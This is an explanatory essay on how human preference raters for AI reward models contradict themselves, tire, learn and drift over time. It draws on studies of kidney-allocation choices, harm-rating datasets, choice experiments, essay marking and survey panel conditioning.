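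These rates are probably lower than they would be on ordinary items, because the researchers chose 50 items per task on which earlier raters had disagreed. The rates also come from classification tasks, not comparisons of chatbot responses.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to explain why people disagree about an item. If raters disagree with each other but each repeats their own answer, the item is probably a matter of opinion. If they also contradict themselves, it is probably ambiguous or difficult. To test this, two researchers classified items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their categories had no clear relationship with either kind of agreement. But the two researchers hardly agreed on some tasks, so the result is only weak evidence against the idea.

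### Choosing who gets a kidney

The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues provides much more evidence on repeated choices between two options. In each session, participants made 60 choices between two patients described by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of children, past violent crimes and years of life the transplant would add. Sessions took about 22 minutes and were an average of 45 hours apart.

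Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the two patients each time to make the repeats harder to recognise. In the two easiest comparisons, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two hardest, four favoured each.

The 404 people in the analysis each saw every repeated comparison at least six times, over three or more sessions. On average, participants departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. These lower rates are not directly comparable with the 32% in the memory study, which measures something different. A person who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give matching answers to two showings only 68% of the time, and a person who departs from it 6% of the time will give matching answers about 89%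 of the time.

The measure also makes people look more consistent than they are, because it uses the same few showings to identify a person's usual answer and to count how often they gave it. Someone who answered six showings by flipping a coin would match their "usual" answer 66% of the time on average.

People were less consistent when the options were close by their own standards. They also tended to be less consistent if they considered more features or took longer to decide. A careful rater who weighs many considerations may therefore change their answer more often than one who looks only at the waiting list, so inconsistency is not necessarily a sign of carelessness.

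### Noise within a session and change between sessions

Repeats within a session and repeats across sessions measure different things. If a person's opinion stays the same during one session, any inconsistency within it is noise. Inconsistency across sessions includes the same noise plus any change from day to day. Saravanan and colleagues' formula for differences between people also works for differences between sessions. If p is the person's probability of picking A in a given session, then

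disagreement across sessions − disagreement within a session = 2 × variance of p between sessions

For example, if people contradict themselves 15% of the time within a session and 25% across sessions, the variance of p is 0.05, and p typically varies by about 22 percentage points from session to session. If the two rates are equal, there is no sign that p changes between sessions. Raters' memory of their earlier answers makes answers within a session match more often than they otherwise would, which exaggerates the change between sessions.

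Keswani and colleagues collected the data needed for this calculation, but they combined all showings of a comparison into one score and didn't separately report agreement within sessions. The 6% to 20% therefore mixes noise with change, and the published results don't show how much of each.

They also looked for change by fitting a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, using the eight features as predictors. They then compared each person's models with one another by their predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. The models agreed less when more time had passed between the sessions, which noise alone would not explain. But the correlation was weak (−0.12), and people also gained practice as time passed.

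The researchers then divided participants at the median on both the consistency of their answers and the agreement between their models. This gave 147 people who were stable on both measures, 153 who were unstable on both, and 104 with mixed results. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's choices, had an error rate 0.16 higher for the unstable group than for the stable group. For GPT-2, an early language model trained on half of everyone's choices, the difference was only 0.05. GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in every group, probably because a model trained on pooled choices misses what is particular to each person, even someone very consistent.

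The difference of 0.16 is not evidence that people's preferences changed, because the researchers formed the groups by how noisy the answers were, and noisy answers are harder to predict, as the accuracy ceiling shows. A better test was to train on one session and predict later ones. For the least stable group, errors increased with the number of comparisons since training in three of four cases. This suggests change, but the increase was only a few percentage points.

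People with consistent answers also seemed to rely more and more on the one feature that mattered most to them. In the least stable group, the weights of different features seemed to keep shifting. That second finding is weak because the measure adds up the shifts between sessions, so it can never fall, and because purely random answers would also make the estimated weights shift.

### Inconsistency in existing datasets

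Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference labels often don't reflect genuine preferences. People may answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever stands out. The researchers looked for such cases in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are.

PRISM reports 683 cases in which the same person rated responses to very similar prompts. In 136 of these, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, response and model were identical. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

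These 44 cases don't show how often people are inconsistent, because all of them come from pairs whose scores already differed by at least 15 points. Calculating a rate would also require the number of identical repeats with similar scores, which the paper doesn't give. The cases don't show change over days either, since PRISM participants gave all their ratings in one task. Participants also rated several responses side by side, so a plain greeting may have scored lower when the alternatives were better.

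Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to a lack of any real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to confusion about the task and one to a genuine but unsettled opinion. They chose between the first two categories largely by content. They assumed that someone who changed their score for a greeting had no preference, but they counted a changed score for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as a preference formed on the spot. Their finding that all inconsistencies on generic content reflected a lack of preference therefore follows mostly from how they defined the categories.

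PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the researchers compared each person's ratings of seven pairs of similar prompts. They counted 240 of 673 cases (36%) as inconsistent because the ratings differed by at least 15 points. But in 392 of these cases, the researchers themselves judged one prompt more harmful than the other. A rater who noticed this and scored the more harmful prompt 20 points higher would count as inconsistent.

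For the three pairs with the same meaning, the ratings were more than 30 points apart in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Wording can change a rating a great deal, but three pairs are too few to estimate how often it does.

The individual examples are convincing, but the overall rates need checking because some of the published figures also conflict. The reported average gap across all 683 PRISM pairs is 23.7 points. Four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15, so the others would have to differ by nearly 60 on average, yet the 44 identical ones averaged 35. For PluriHarms, a later breakdown of the same 673 cases implies about 370 differences of more than 15 points, not 240.

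### Stable principles, unstable choices

When Kirk and colleagues showed returning PRISM participants the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92% stood by them. The participants seem much more consistent by this measure, but showing people their own words makes it easy to say yes. A retest would have asked them to write a new description without seeing the old one.

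Participants could also edit their descriptions, and 47% did. Kirk and colleagues call the edits small, but they averaged 121 characters, about the length of a sentence, in descriptions that were originally two to five sentences long. When the researchers grouped the wishes in the descriptions by theme, only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% of participants to 50%.

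Broad wishes like these leave many comparisons open, so a rater's choices can change even if their wishes don't. For example, wanting honest and concise answers does little to help a rater choose between two responses that are both honest and concise. A description of a rater's wishes may therefore stay valid longer than their individual labels, though it settles fewer comparisons.

### Rewarding consistent raters

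Developers can also use retests to check the quality of raters' work. Usually an expert relabels a sample, but the expert may disagree with a careful rater because their tastes differ. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated that even under ideal conditions, expert relabeling would need 100 to 500 labels per rater on three of the four datasets they examined. They propose giving raters some comparisons twice and checking whether the answers match.

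In their model, a rater judges a share η of comparisons carefully and guesses on the rest. Even when careful, the rater answers at random with probability δ on the repeat. This gives

retest agreement = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ = 0.1, a rater who is careful 95% of the time repeats about 93% of their answers, and one who is careful 80% of the time repeats 86%. A hundred repeats would usually be enough to tell the two raters apart. Liu and colleagues use the agreement rate to set pay, as a fixed bonus for passing a threshold or as a payment that rises steadily with agreement. In their analysis, the rising payment needs fewer repeats than the fixed bonus to come close to the ideal contract, which the company could offer if it observed carefulness directly.

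This all depends on δ being small and known. The 68% in the memory study would fit raters who are careful on only 36% of comparisons and never change their answers on those. It would fit equally well with raters who are always careful but find most of the comparisons close. A bonus for agreement would pay both groups the same, though only the first group deserves to be paid less.

Such a bonus could also change how people judge, because the easiest way to be consistent is to follow a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer response. Shuffling the positions of the responses stops people from always choosing the left one, but it doesn't stop them from choosing by length. In the kidney study, people who used fewer features were more consistent, so paying for consistency might favour simpler judgements over better ones.

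*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses retests to set participants' weights rather than their pay. For each of 1,800 scenes, ten participants chose any number of five actions they would like a robot to take. Twenty scenes appeared twice, unmarked. Each participant's weight in the benchmark's overall score was the share of their yes-or-no decisions that stayed the same the second time. The weights don't affect the labels or the training of any model.

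The effect on the score is probably mild. Participants selected 2.24 of the five actions on average. Someone who selected that many at random would repeat about half of their decisions, and so would count about half as much as a perfectly consistent participant. Correcting for chance would bring that person's weight close to zero.

It is also unclear how much raters differ in consistency. In Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, the 16 raters' consistency rates ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. With 200 repeated items per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about three points, so a ranking of these raters by consistency would partly reflect luck.

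Dropping inconsistent raters can also change the overall verdict. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13 points higher for harm on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority view on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a sign that inconsistent raters bias the data towards leniency, but the scale itself could cause much of the pattern. Strict raters who score nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 have little room to differ from themselves by 15 points, so they will look consistent even if they pay little attention. Filtering would then remove lenient raters as well as careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering by consistency gives a better reward model.

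### Which session should count

When a rater prefers A on Monday and B on Thursday, a developer has to decide how to use the two labels. Keswani and colleagues point out that the right choice depends on why the answer changed. If the rater has no firm preference, both labels are equally good evidence, and the developer should average them. If the rater has reconsidered and changed their mind, the later label should count for more. If the rater was tired on Thursday, the earlier label should count for more.

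The order of a rater's answers can help distinguish a change of mind from noise. Over four sessions, a rater who answers A, A, B, B and one who answers A, B, A, B have the same consistency score, but only the first looks like someone who changed their mind. With so few answers, either pattern can easily arise by chance. A developer could check whether the first pattern appears more often across many people and comparisons than it would by chance.

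Even a clear trend can have more than one explanation. The people in the kidney study who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been saving effort. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, and suggest asking people for their reasons. A developer could, for instance, show raters their two conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. Training a reward model on all the labels together gives each session's answer equal weight, which is right only if the change was noise.

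## How raters learn, tire and drift as they work

A rater whose answers change over months of work may have become more or less careful, or may have come to value different things. A small extension of the Bradley-Terry formula helps to separate these changes. If Δ is the difference between the scores of two responses, r(A) − r(B), then

P(A over B) = σ(λ × Δ)

The factor λ is the rater's precision, which economists call scale. A rater with λ = 0 picks at random, and one with a very high λ almost always picks the response with the higher score. Learning should raise λ, and fatigue should lower it.

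### Precision and criterion

Suppose the true reward difference Δ between responses A and B is 1, and a rater's precision λ is 0.8 on their first labels, 1.2 once they know the task and 0.9 when they are tired. The rater picks A 69%, 77% and 71% of the time, respectively. They favour A at every stage, but the reward model has no term for λ, so it learns a difference of 0.8, 1.2 or 0.9 depending on when the labels were collected. If it trains on an equal mix of all three, it learns a difference of 0.96.

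If low precision shrinks every difference by the same factor, the ranking of responses stays the same, but uneven shrinkage can reverse it. Suppose response X is 1.0 better than a standard answer and Y is 1.2 better. If practised raters with a precision of 1.2 judge X and tired raters with a precision of 0.9 judge Y, the reward model learns 1.2 for X and 1.08 for Y. Showing the comparisons in random order prevents this on average, but a developer can't randomise everything. Anthropic's workers, for example, chose a response at every turn of a conversation, so they always judged later turns after earlier ones.

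A change in the rater's criterion, or what the rater values, alters Δ itself. Suppose A is more accurate and B is friendlier. A newcomer gives A 1.5 points for accuracy and B 1.0 for friendliness, so Δ is 0.5 and the newcomer picks A 62% of the time. After several hundred comparisons, the same rater still gives A 1.5 points but gives B 2.0, so Δ is −0.5 and the rater picks A 38% of the time. No positive value of λ could produce that reversal, and more labels from this rater would only increase the reward model's confidence that B is better. Whether this counts as bias depends on whose judgement the developer wants. If the rater has learned to notice errors that newcomers miss, the later criterion may be better.

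One comparison can't show which change has happened. A fall from 73% to 69% could come from a drop in the precision λ from 1 to 0.8 or from the same drop in the difference Δ. Several comparisons can help, because precision multiplies all differences by the same factor. With λ = 0.8, shares of 62%, 73% and 88% become 60%, 69% and 83%. A new taste for brevity would affect only the comparisons in which one response is longer. The method fails if all of a rater's preferences weaken in the same proportion, since that looks the same as a loss of precision. Consistency checks within a session don't detect a new criterion either, because a rater can apply a new rule as consistently as the old one.

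### Accuracy over months of image labeling

In the largest study of long tenure, Hata and colleagues measured the accuracy of Mechanical Turk workers who had completed at least 100 assignments in one of three image tasks, and found almost no change.

| Task | Labels from all workers | Workers with 100 or more assignments | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe parts of an image | 5.4 million | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
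| Write questions and answers about an image | 0.8 million | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Check other people's questions and answers | about 2.5 million | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individual workers' accuracy changed more than these averages suggest. In each task, a typical worker's accuracy rose or fell by about three points, although some of that must be chance.

Workers' early accuracy also predicted their later accuracy. For the question-writing task, the researchers used each worker's accuracy on the first five assignments, each containing 14 questions and answers, to predict their accuracy on the last tenth of their work. The average error was 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 when they predicted the overall average for everyone. The test covered only people who completed at least 200 assignments, so it doesn't show how well a short trial predicts the work of people who soon leave.

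Accuracy stayed flat, but workers became faster and more repetitive. The time to check one answer fell from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4. The share of distinct word pairs fell from 82% to 78% in descriptions and from 61% to 54% in written questions. A few workers ended up submitting sentences so generic that they would fit almost any picture, and these counted as accurate because they were still true.

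Preference labels could change in the same way without any loss of measured quality. Hata and colleagues judged accuracy by majority vote, which works well for factual questions, such as whether a zebra has stripes. They sent 15,000 items to new workers six months later, and the new majority agreed with the old one 99.3% of the time. Questions of taste have no fixed answer. If everyone on a panel grew tired of long answers at the same rate, each rater would still agree with the majority, and their measured accuracy would stay flat while the reward model learned to favour shorter and shorter responses. Asking new people to judge the same comparisons would expose the shift.

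There is also more reason to expect raters to drift when they judge writing by taste than when they label facts, such as whether an animal in a picture has stripes. Someone who has read the same cheerful opening line a thousand times may well have come to dislike it.

### Learning and fatigue in repeated choices

Choice experiments in economics are closer to preference labeling. In these surveys, people choose repeatedly between hypothetical options, such as a slow free road and a fast toll road. Economists analyse the answers with a relative of the Bradley-Terry formula and can estimate λ separately for each choice in the sequence.

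Much of the worry about fatigue in choice surveys goes back to a 1994 study by Bradley and Daly, in which precision fell as people worked through up to 16 choices. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, analysed nine samples from five surveys in which each person made eight to 16 choices in random order. They found no consistent fall in precision and some signs of learning. In one sample of 1,110 people in Atlanta, precision was 23% higher on the eighth choice than on the first. The 1994 result may have come from the study's unusual design, which built all of a person's choices from the same nine options, so people kept seeing the same options again.

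The sharpest apparent fall was among 1,725 Danish travellers, whose estimated precision dropped by 65% between their first and second choices. Fatigue is very unlikely to set in after one question. Many people had picked the left-hand option the first time out of habit, which made their choices easy to predict. As the habit faded, their choices became less predictable but more informative about what they wanted. In the formula, a bias towards the left-hand option belongs in Δ, so the apparent change in precision was actually a change in criterion.

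Changes in precision made almost no difference to the relative importance of time and money. In the Atlanta sample, the estimated value of an hour's travel time was $8.12 without an adjustment for precision and $8.09 with one. Tastes were less stable. Allowing them to vary from choice to choice improved the fit in eight of the nine samples, although the test overstates the evidence because it treats a person's choices as independent. Most of the variation followed no clear pattern.

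Other experiments differ on when learning ends and whether fatigue follows. Hess and colleagues cite studies in which precision rose over the first six, nine or ten choices, and others that found no change. Whether people answer by mail or online may matter too. Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, asked one group by mail and another online about high-speed internet service. The mail group answered consistently throughout, while the online group's answers became less precise. The online result is more worrying for preference labeling, which nearly always happens on a screen, but the two groups may also have contained different kinds of people.

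People may also change in different ways, or not at all. Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, analysed 16 choices by each of 624 people in Ireland about paying to save rare fish. They estimated that about two-thirds of people kept the same tastes and the same precision throughout. The rest were split about equally between people whose tastes changed and people whose precision changed. These shares are rough, because the model did not allow for people who changed in both ways. Still, if most raters are stable, an average learning curve would describe few of them well.

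### When raters grow apart

A panel can seem to lose precision even though each member is as precise as before, because pooling people with different tastes shrinks the preference that a reward model learns. If people prefer A by 1 point on average and the standard deviation of their preferences grows from 1 to 2, the learned preference falls from 0.83 to 0.61. An analyst who ignores differences between people would see this as a loss of about a quarter of the panel's precision.

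This may be one reason why studies of fatigue disagree. In *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited*, Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014) use choices about the management of Polish forests to show that the size of a measured learning or fatigue effect depends on whether the analysis allows people to differ in taste and precision. They found that using too few choices made the problem worse. The Atlanta results also changed when Hess and colleagues allowed tastes to differ between people. The sample with the 23% rise no longer showed a significant change in precision, while another sample that had seemed stable now did.

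A much longer experiment suggests that people's preferences do diverge over time. In *Polarization of Tastes*, Gajderowicz and Grotkowska (2019) asked 801 students and recent graduates in Warsaw to rank job offers in nine online sessions of 16 tasks each. Of these, 643 completed all nine sessions. The time per task fell from 71 seconds at the start to 28 at the end.

As they worked, participants on average gradually placed more weight on pay, so they would give up less of it for a secure contract. The change between neighbouring tasks was usually too small to detect, but results from sessions far apart mostly differed significantly. The drift slowed over time, as if people were settling on a view. Participants also came to differ more from one another in how much they valued a secure contract, although each person's own valuation fluctuated about as much as before.

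Gajderowicz and Grotkowska interpret this as people discovering what they want, which differs from person to person. Fatigue could also contribute, since someone who spends 28 seconds ranking four jobs may look mainly at the salary. Some participants in the kidney study likewise came to rely on fewer features. The finding that individuals stayed steady is less certain than the drift in the average. The researchers estimated each person's tastes from four tasks at a time. With so little data, the method relies heavily on the group average, which may make individuals look steadier than they are.

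In a standing panel, such polarization would raise between-rater variance over time. The labels from a panel of 40 would then be equivalent to fewer independent labels in the sixth month than in the first, even if all 40 people stayed and worked as carefully as before.

### Drift in essay marking

Examination boards have the same problem as a developer with a standing panel, because the same markers score thousands of essays over weeks or years. The boards mostly study severity, a marker's tendency to give low scores.

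Experience seems to do little to prevent drift. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) compared novice markers, experienced markers and team leaders. The three groups were about equally accurate overall, and their accuracy changed in similar ways over time, but individual markers' accuracy varied significantly as they worked.

Markers can also become more alike. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay markers in five successive periods and found that it drifted towards the average. In preference data, such convergence would reduce disagreement and make each label seem more informative. This would be a real improvement if raters were learning to spot the same errors, but if they were picking up a house style from instructions and from one another, the panel would lose the differences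 of opinion that a developer may have hired it to measure. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT shared a chat room with the researchers, and a house style could have spread there.

Drift can have a small effect on final scores. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, a summary by the test-scoring company Measurement Inc., reports that mathematics marking stayed fairly stable and that markers of short English answers became slightly more severe. Essay markers became stricter on some traits and more lenient on others. Overall, drift changed students' results by less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points.

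That reassurance applies only partly to preference labels. A general rise in severity matters even less for them, because it cancels out in a pairwise choice, but opposite changes on different traits matter more. If markers grow stricter about grammar and more lenient about ideas, the average score may not move, but an untidy essay with good ideas and a tidy one without any can swap ranks. That swap changes Δ in a pairwise comparison, and a reward model would learn the change.

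### The order of questions

Raters' answers can also change within minutes, depending on what they have just judged. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues in which people decided whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. People said yes to the hate speech question for 46.6% of tweets when it came first and 39.3% when it came second. The order made much less difference to the offensive language question, for which the figures were 33.8% and 35.4% respectively.

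Kern and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 3,000 tweets, randomly assigning 917 American crowdworkers to one of five layouts. Switching the order of the two questions for each tweet changed the hate-speech rate by only 1.4 points, from 29.6% to 28.2%, so the seven-point gap in the earlier experiment may be unusually large.

In two of the layouts, people answered one question about each of up to 50 tweets, then went through the same tweets again with the other question. They found offensive language in 59.0% of tweets when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech, the rates were 33.5% and 31.8%. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second round. People's criteria may also have changed because they had just read all the tweets and could compare each with the rest.

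The layouts also affected models trained on the labels. On a common test set, the models' accuracy at detecting offensive language, adjusted for how often each answer occurred, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2%. This modest gap came entirely from how the researchers arranged the questions.

Using fresh raters doesn't remove order effects, because they too answer questions in some order. If a developer always asks which response is safer before asking which is better, thinking about safety may influence every rater's second answer in the same way. Varying the order between raters at least lets the developer measure the effect.

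### Distressing work

Tiredness and habit may affect each rater differently, so some of the errors will cancel out. But working conditions that many raters share could push their labels in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that this happens when people spend long periods judging distressing material. They suggest that strained raters come to prefer responses that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them unconditionally and delay advice.

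If a share f of labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises their probability of choosing such a response by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and the reward model learns a reward difference of 0.12 where there should be none. Hiring more people under the same conditions leaves this shift unchanged.

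Training the language model can then enlarge it. Developers usually penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. If κ is the strength of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of the favoured response over the other by e^(0.12/κ), which is about 3.3 when κ = 0.1.

These numbers are all illustrative. Nobody has measured f or δ, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of the effect in preference raters. The public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material for safety systems. Some of these workers may also do preference work for the same vendors, and preference raters can themselves meet prompts about suicide or abuse, but neither fact shows that their choices shift.

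Under the proposal, an auditor with rater identifiers and timestamps could check whether a rater's choices drift as their recent share of distressing prompts rises, and whether many raters drift at the same time. The auditor would have to allow for changes in topics, instructions and model versions. Without such records, the auditor can only compare finished models' replies to 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, ordinary facts and borderline safety questions. A model that is especially validating when people are in distress would fit the hypothesis, but that could also be because its developer wanted it to be kind.

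The planned pilot study can't settle the matter either. It compares three stages in the training of Tulu 3, an open model whose preference training used new comparisons judged by GPT-4o rather than human raters. The pilot therefore tests whether the measures of emotional style work. A direct test would randomly assign some raters to distressing prompts and others to ordinary ones, then have both groups judge the same comparisons. It would need ethical review because the work could harm the raters.

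Comparing long-serving raters with new ones could miss the effect. If the raters who suffer most leave first, those who remain will look unaffected.

### Tenure and model versions

Fresh raters are still learning the task. If people need six to ten choices to learn it, as in some of the choice experiments, a design with three labels per person collects every label during the learning stage. With one label per person, every label is a first choice, and many of the Danish travellers made their first choice by just picking the option on the left. Shuffling the two responses stops this habit from favouring either one, but the labels are still a poor measure of what people prefer.

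For close comparisons, the information in a label grows with the square of the rater's precision, λ. If precision is 0.8 on a first label and 1.2 after practice, 12,000 first labels carry about as much information as 5,300 practised ones. Even with this serious loss, fresh raters would still be far ahead of the 40-person panel on the question of response length, where the panel's 12,000 labels were equivalent to about 752 independent ones. Practice could restore the lost precision, but ten practice comparisons at two minutes each would take 12,000 people a total of 4,000 hours, ten times as long as the judging itself, compared with about 13 hours for 40 people.

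A standing panel learns the task quickly, but its raters keep gaining experience while the models change. Suppose a panel prefers a developer's model to a fixed competitor 60% of the time in January, and prefers the developer's next model to the same competitor 70% of the time in June. The new model may be better. The raters may instead have become more precise, but this could explain only a small part of the rise, since a 20% gain in precision would turn 60% into 62%. Or they may have come to like the developer's style after reading it for five months, in which case the new model might be no better than the old one.

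More labels from the same panel won't separate these explanations. If a is the monthly effect of tenure on the panel's choices and b is the monthly effect of everything else that changes, including the models, then after t months the total change is

(a × t) + (b × t) = (a + b) × t

If all the raters joined at the same time, we can estimate only the sum a + b. Repeating the January comparisons in June as anchor items rules out a change in the model responses themselves. But by then the raters will have seen five months of newer models, which may have raised their expectations, so a change in their answers might not come from rating itself.

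Fresh raters are new to the project in every round, so tenure can't explain a change between rounds, but their labels can't show how tenure affects rating. Comparing newcomers with veterans in a rotating panel can separate the effect of tenure from other changes between rounds, but only if each intake resembles the one before. If the January intake came from a freelance site and the June intake from a vendor's trained staff, for example, a gap between veterans and newcomers could reflect where they were recruited rather than how long they had been rating.

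## What survey research knows about changing people by asking them

Survey researchers have compared new respondents with repeat respondents for decades, because survey panels pose the same problem as rater panels. In 1940, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld asked whether repeated interviews might influence people's opinions. Researchers now use the term "panel conditioning" for changes in people's answers or behaviour that result from having taken part before.

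Asking people the same questions repeatedly sometimes changes what they do. *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency* (Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of an employment panel in which unemployed people joined more government job programmes the more often interviewers asked about those programmes. Official employment records confirmed that they had joined. In other cases only the answer changes, as when someone finally admits to a habit they have had for years. A reward model learns the same thing from a rater whose taste has changed as from one who has found a quicker way to fill in the form.

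### How taking part could change a rater's labels

A survey question can set people thinking after the interview ends. They may look something up, talk to friends or follow the news more closely, and so form opinions on issues they had never considered. A rater who couldn't decide between two answers about antibiotics might read up on the subject that evening and prefer the accurate answer next time. A developer who wants accuracy will welcome this change in the rater's criterion, but the rater no longer judges like a user who hasn't read up on the subject.

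Opinions may also harden. Each time people answer questions on a topic, their view comes to mind more easily, and they may pay less attention to anything that contradicts it. Suppose one rater picks the more cautious of two responses 60% of the time and another does so 40% of the time. If their preferences harden to 80% and 20%, the average stays at 50%, so a reward model learns the same thing as before. The two raters look more reliable, because their expected retest agreement rises from 52% to 68%. But the variance between them grows from 0.01 to 0.09, and a developer studying such a panel would think the public was much more divided about caution than it is.

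People also learn which answers lead to more questions. Someone who spent ten minutes describing their job in one interview may say in the next that they are out of work, to avoid those questions. A forced choice between A and B gives raters nothing to avoid, since both answers lead to the same next step. But if a form requires a written explanation whenever a rater calls one response "much better", experienced raters might start calling more differences slight. A developer who trains on preference strength would then see smaller gaps between responses, even if the responses differed as much as before.

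People who answer repeatedly may make less effort and settle for the first answer that seems good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing. In questionnaires, it leads to very fast answers, long runs of identical answers and agreement with almost everything. Raters who satisfice would probably judge faster and less precisely, and rely more on features they can see at a glance, such as length.

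Trust could make raters either more or less candid. A rater who finds a rude joke funnier than a polite refusal might pick the refusal at first, then pick the joke in later sessions after seeing that nobody minds. Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024), in *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes*, suggest that panel members can also become less candid. Panel organizers thank their members, pay them and send them newsletters, which may create a sense of belonging and make members more eager for approval. A rater who feels part of a developer's team might likewise become less willing to pick the joke.

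### Telling conditioning from attrition and real change

Comparing veterans with newcomers in the same round separates conditioning from other changes over time. But the veterans chose to stay, and they may always have differed from those who left.

In the earlier example, the third of raters who stayed liked long responses more than the others did. If a similar mix of new people joins a year later, the veterans will pick the longer response 66% of the time and the newcomers 60%. Comparing the two groups would make it seem that a year of rating added six points, even though no rater's preferences changed.

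The organizers can solve this by waiting to see which newcomers stay as long as the veterans did, then comparing the veterans' labels with those newcomers' first labels. In the example, these newcomers also picked the longer response 66% of the time at first, so the gap disappears. Any gap that remained would be evidence of conditioning.

Without such a comparison, researchers often adjust for characteristics such as age and education, which works only if those characteristics capture how people who stay in the panel differ from those who leave. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, which describes an Austrian election panel with no separate fresh sample, relates the quality of people's answers in the 23rd wave to the number of waves they had completed. If people who had completed 20 waves answered more carefully, they might already have been careful when they joined.

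### The General Social Survey

The General Social Survey is one of the most widely used datasets in American social science. In 2006, its organizers switched from drawing a new sample each time to a rotating panel, in which people give up to three interviews, two years apart. Halpern-Manners used the change to look for conditioning in *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys* (2013).

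Two groups answered the survey in 2008. The first contained 1,536 people who had joined in 2006 and were giving their second interview. The second contained 1,581 people who were giving their first interview and came back in 2010. Halpern-Manners left out newcomers who didn't return, so everyone in the comparison gave at least two interviews.

The groups differed on 35 of 297 questions (12%) at the usual 5% significance level, when chance alone would produce about 15 differences. At the 1% level, they differed on 21, when chance would produce about three. After a correction for the number of tests, 18 differences (6% of the questions) remained, and about two of those are probably false alarms.

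| Answer in 2008 | Second interview | First interview |
|---|---|---|
| Refused to give information about their phone | 1.2% | 7.9% |
| Refused to report their income | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Said public assistance for Black Americans was about right | 53.5% | 43.6% |
| Said people have a right to make racist speeches in public | 67.1% | 60.8% |
| Said sex before marriage is always or almost always wrong | 34.9% | 30.8% |
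| Answered a question about antibiotics correctly | 65.6% | 59.4% |

The lower refusal rates fit the idea that people come to trust the interviewers. On four science questions, including the one about antibiotics, returning respondents answered correctly more often, by four to six points, perhaps because they had looked up the answers. None of the four differences remained significant after the correction, and returning respondents didn't do better on every knowledge question, so the evidence that they learned is only suggestive.

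The share of questions affected is probably higher than 6%. With about 1,500 people in each group, the comparison would usually detect a five-point gap but would often miss a three-point gap. Many questions went to only some of the respondents, which made gaps on those questions harder to detect.

The matching also has a small flaw, because returning respondents had already stayed in the study for two years when they answered, while newcomers had to stay for the two years afterward. Someone who died in 2009 could count in the first group but not in the second. This could explain a little of the difference in the share of people who were divorced or widowed (25.9% of returning respondents and 21.6% of newcomers).

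To check the method, Halpern-Manners compared the groups on 19 questions that were new to everyone in 2008. The groups differed on one, as expected by chance, which suggests that they were otherwise alike. If returning respondents had become more trusting in general, they should also have answered some of the new questions differently, especially those about sexual partners and unwanted advances. Nineteen questions make a weak test, but the result fits the idea that people change mainly on matters they have already answered questions about. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche later published the same comparison in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (2017) and concluded that conditioning biases at least some of the survey's questions.

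### The US unemployment rate

The official US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, a rotating panel that interviews each household up to eight times. Each month's sample combines groups of households that have been interviewed different numbers of times, and each group should be nationally representative. But the estimated unemployment rate varies with the number of interviews, a pattern called rotation group bias.

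Conditioning could cause this bias if people learned that saying they were looking for work led to more questions. Bailar examined the bias in a 1975 article, and reviewers still disagree about what the article showed. Pennay and colleagues list it as evidence of conditioning, while Cornesse and colleagues list it among studies that found little or none.

The bias has grown since then. Krueger, Mas and Niu, in *The evolution of rotation group bias*, show that unemployment rates from early interviews have risen sharply relative to those from later ones, with a jump after the survey's 1994 redesign. More households also stopped responding after the redesign. Among households that answered all eight interviews, the bias grew only slightly, so nonresponse probably explains much of the increase. Conditioning could still account for part of the smaller, earlier gap.

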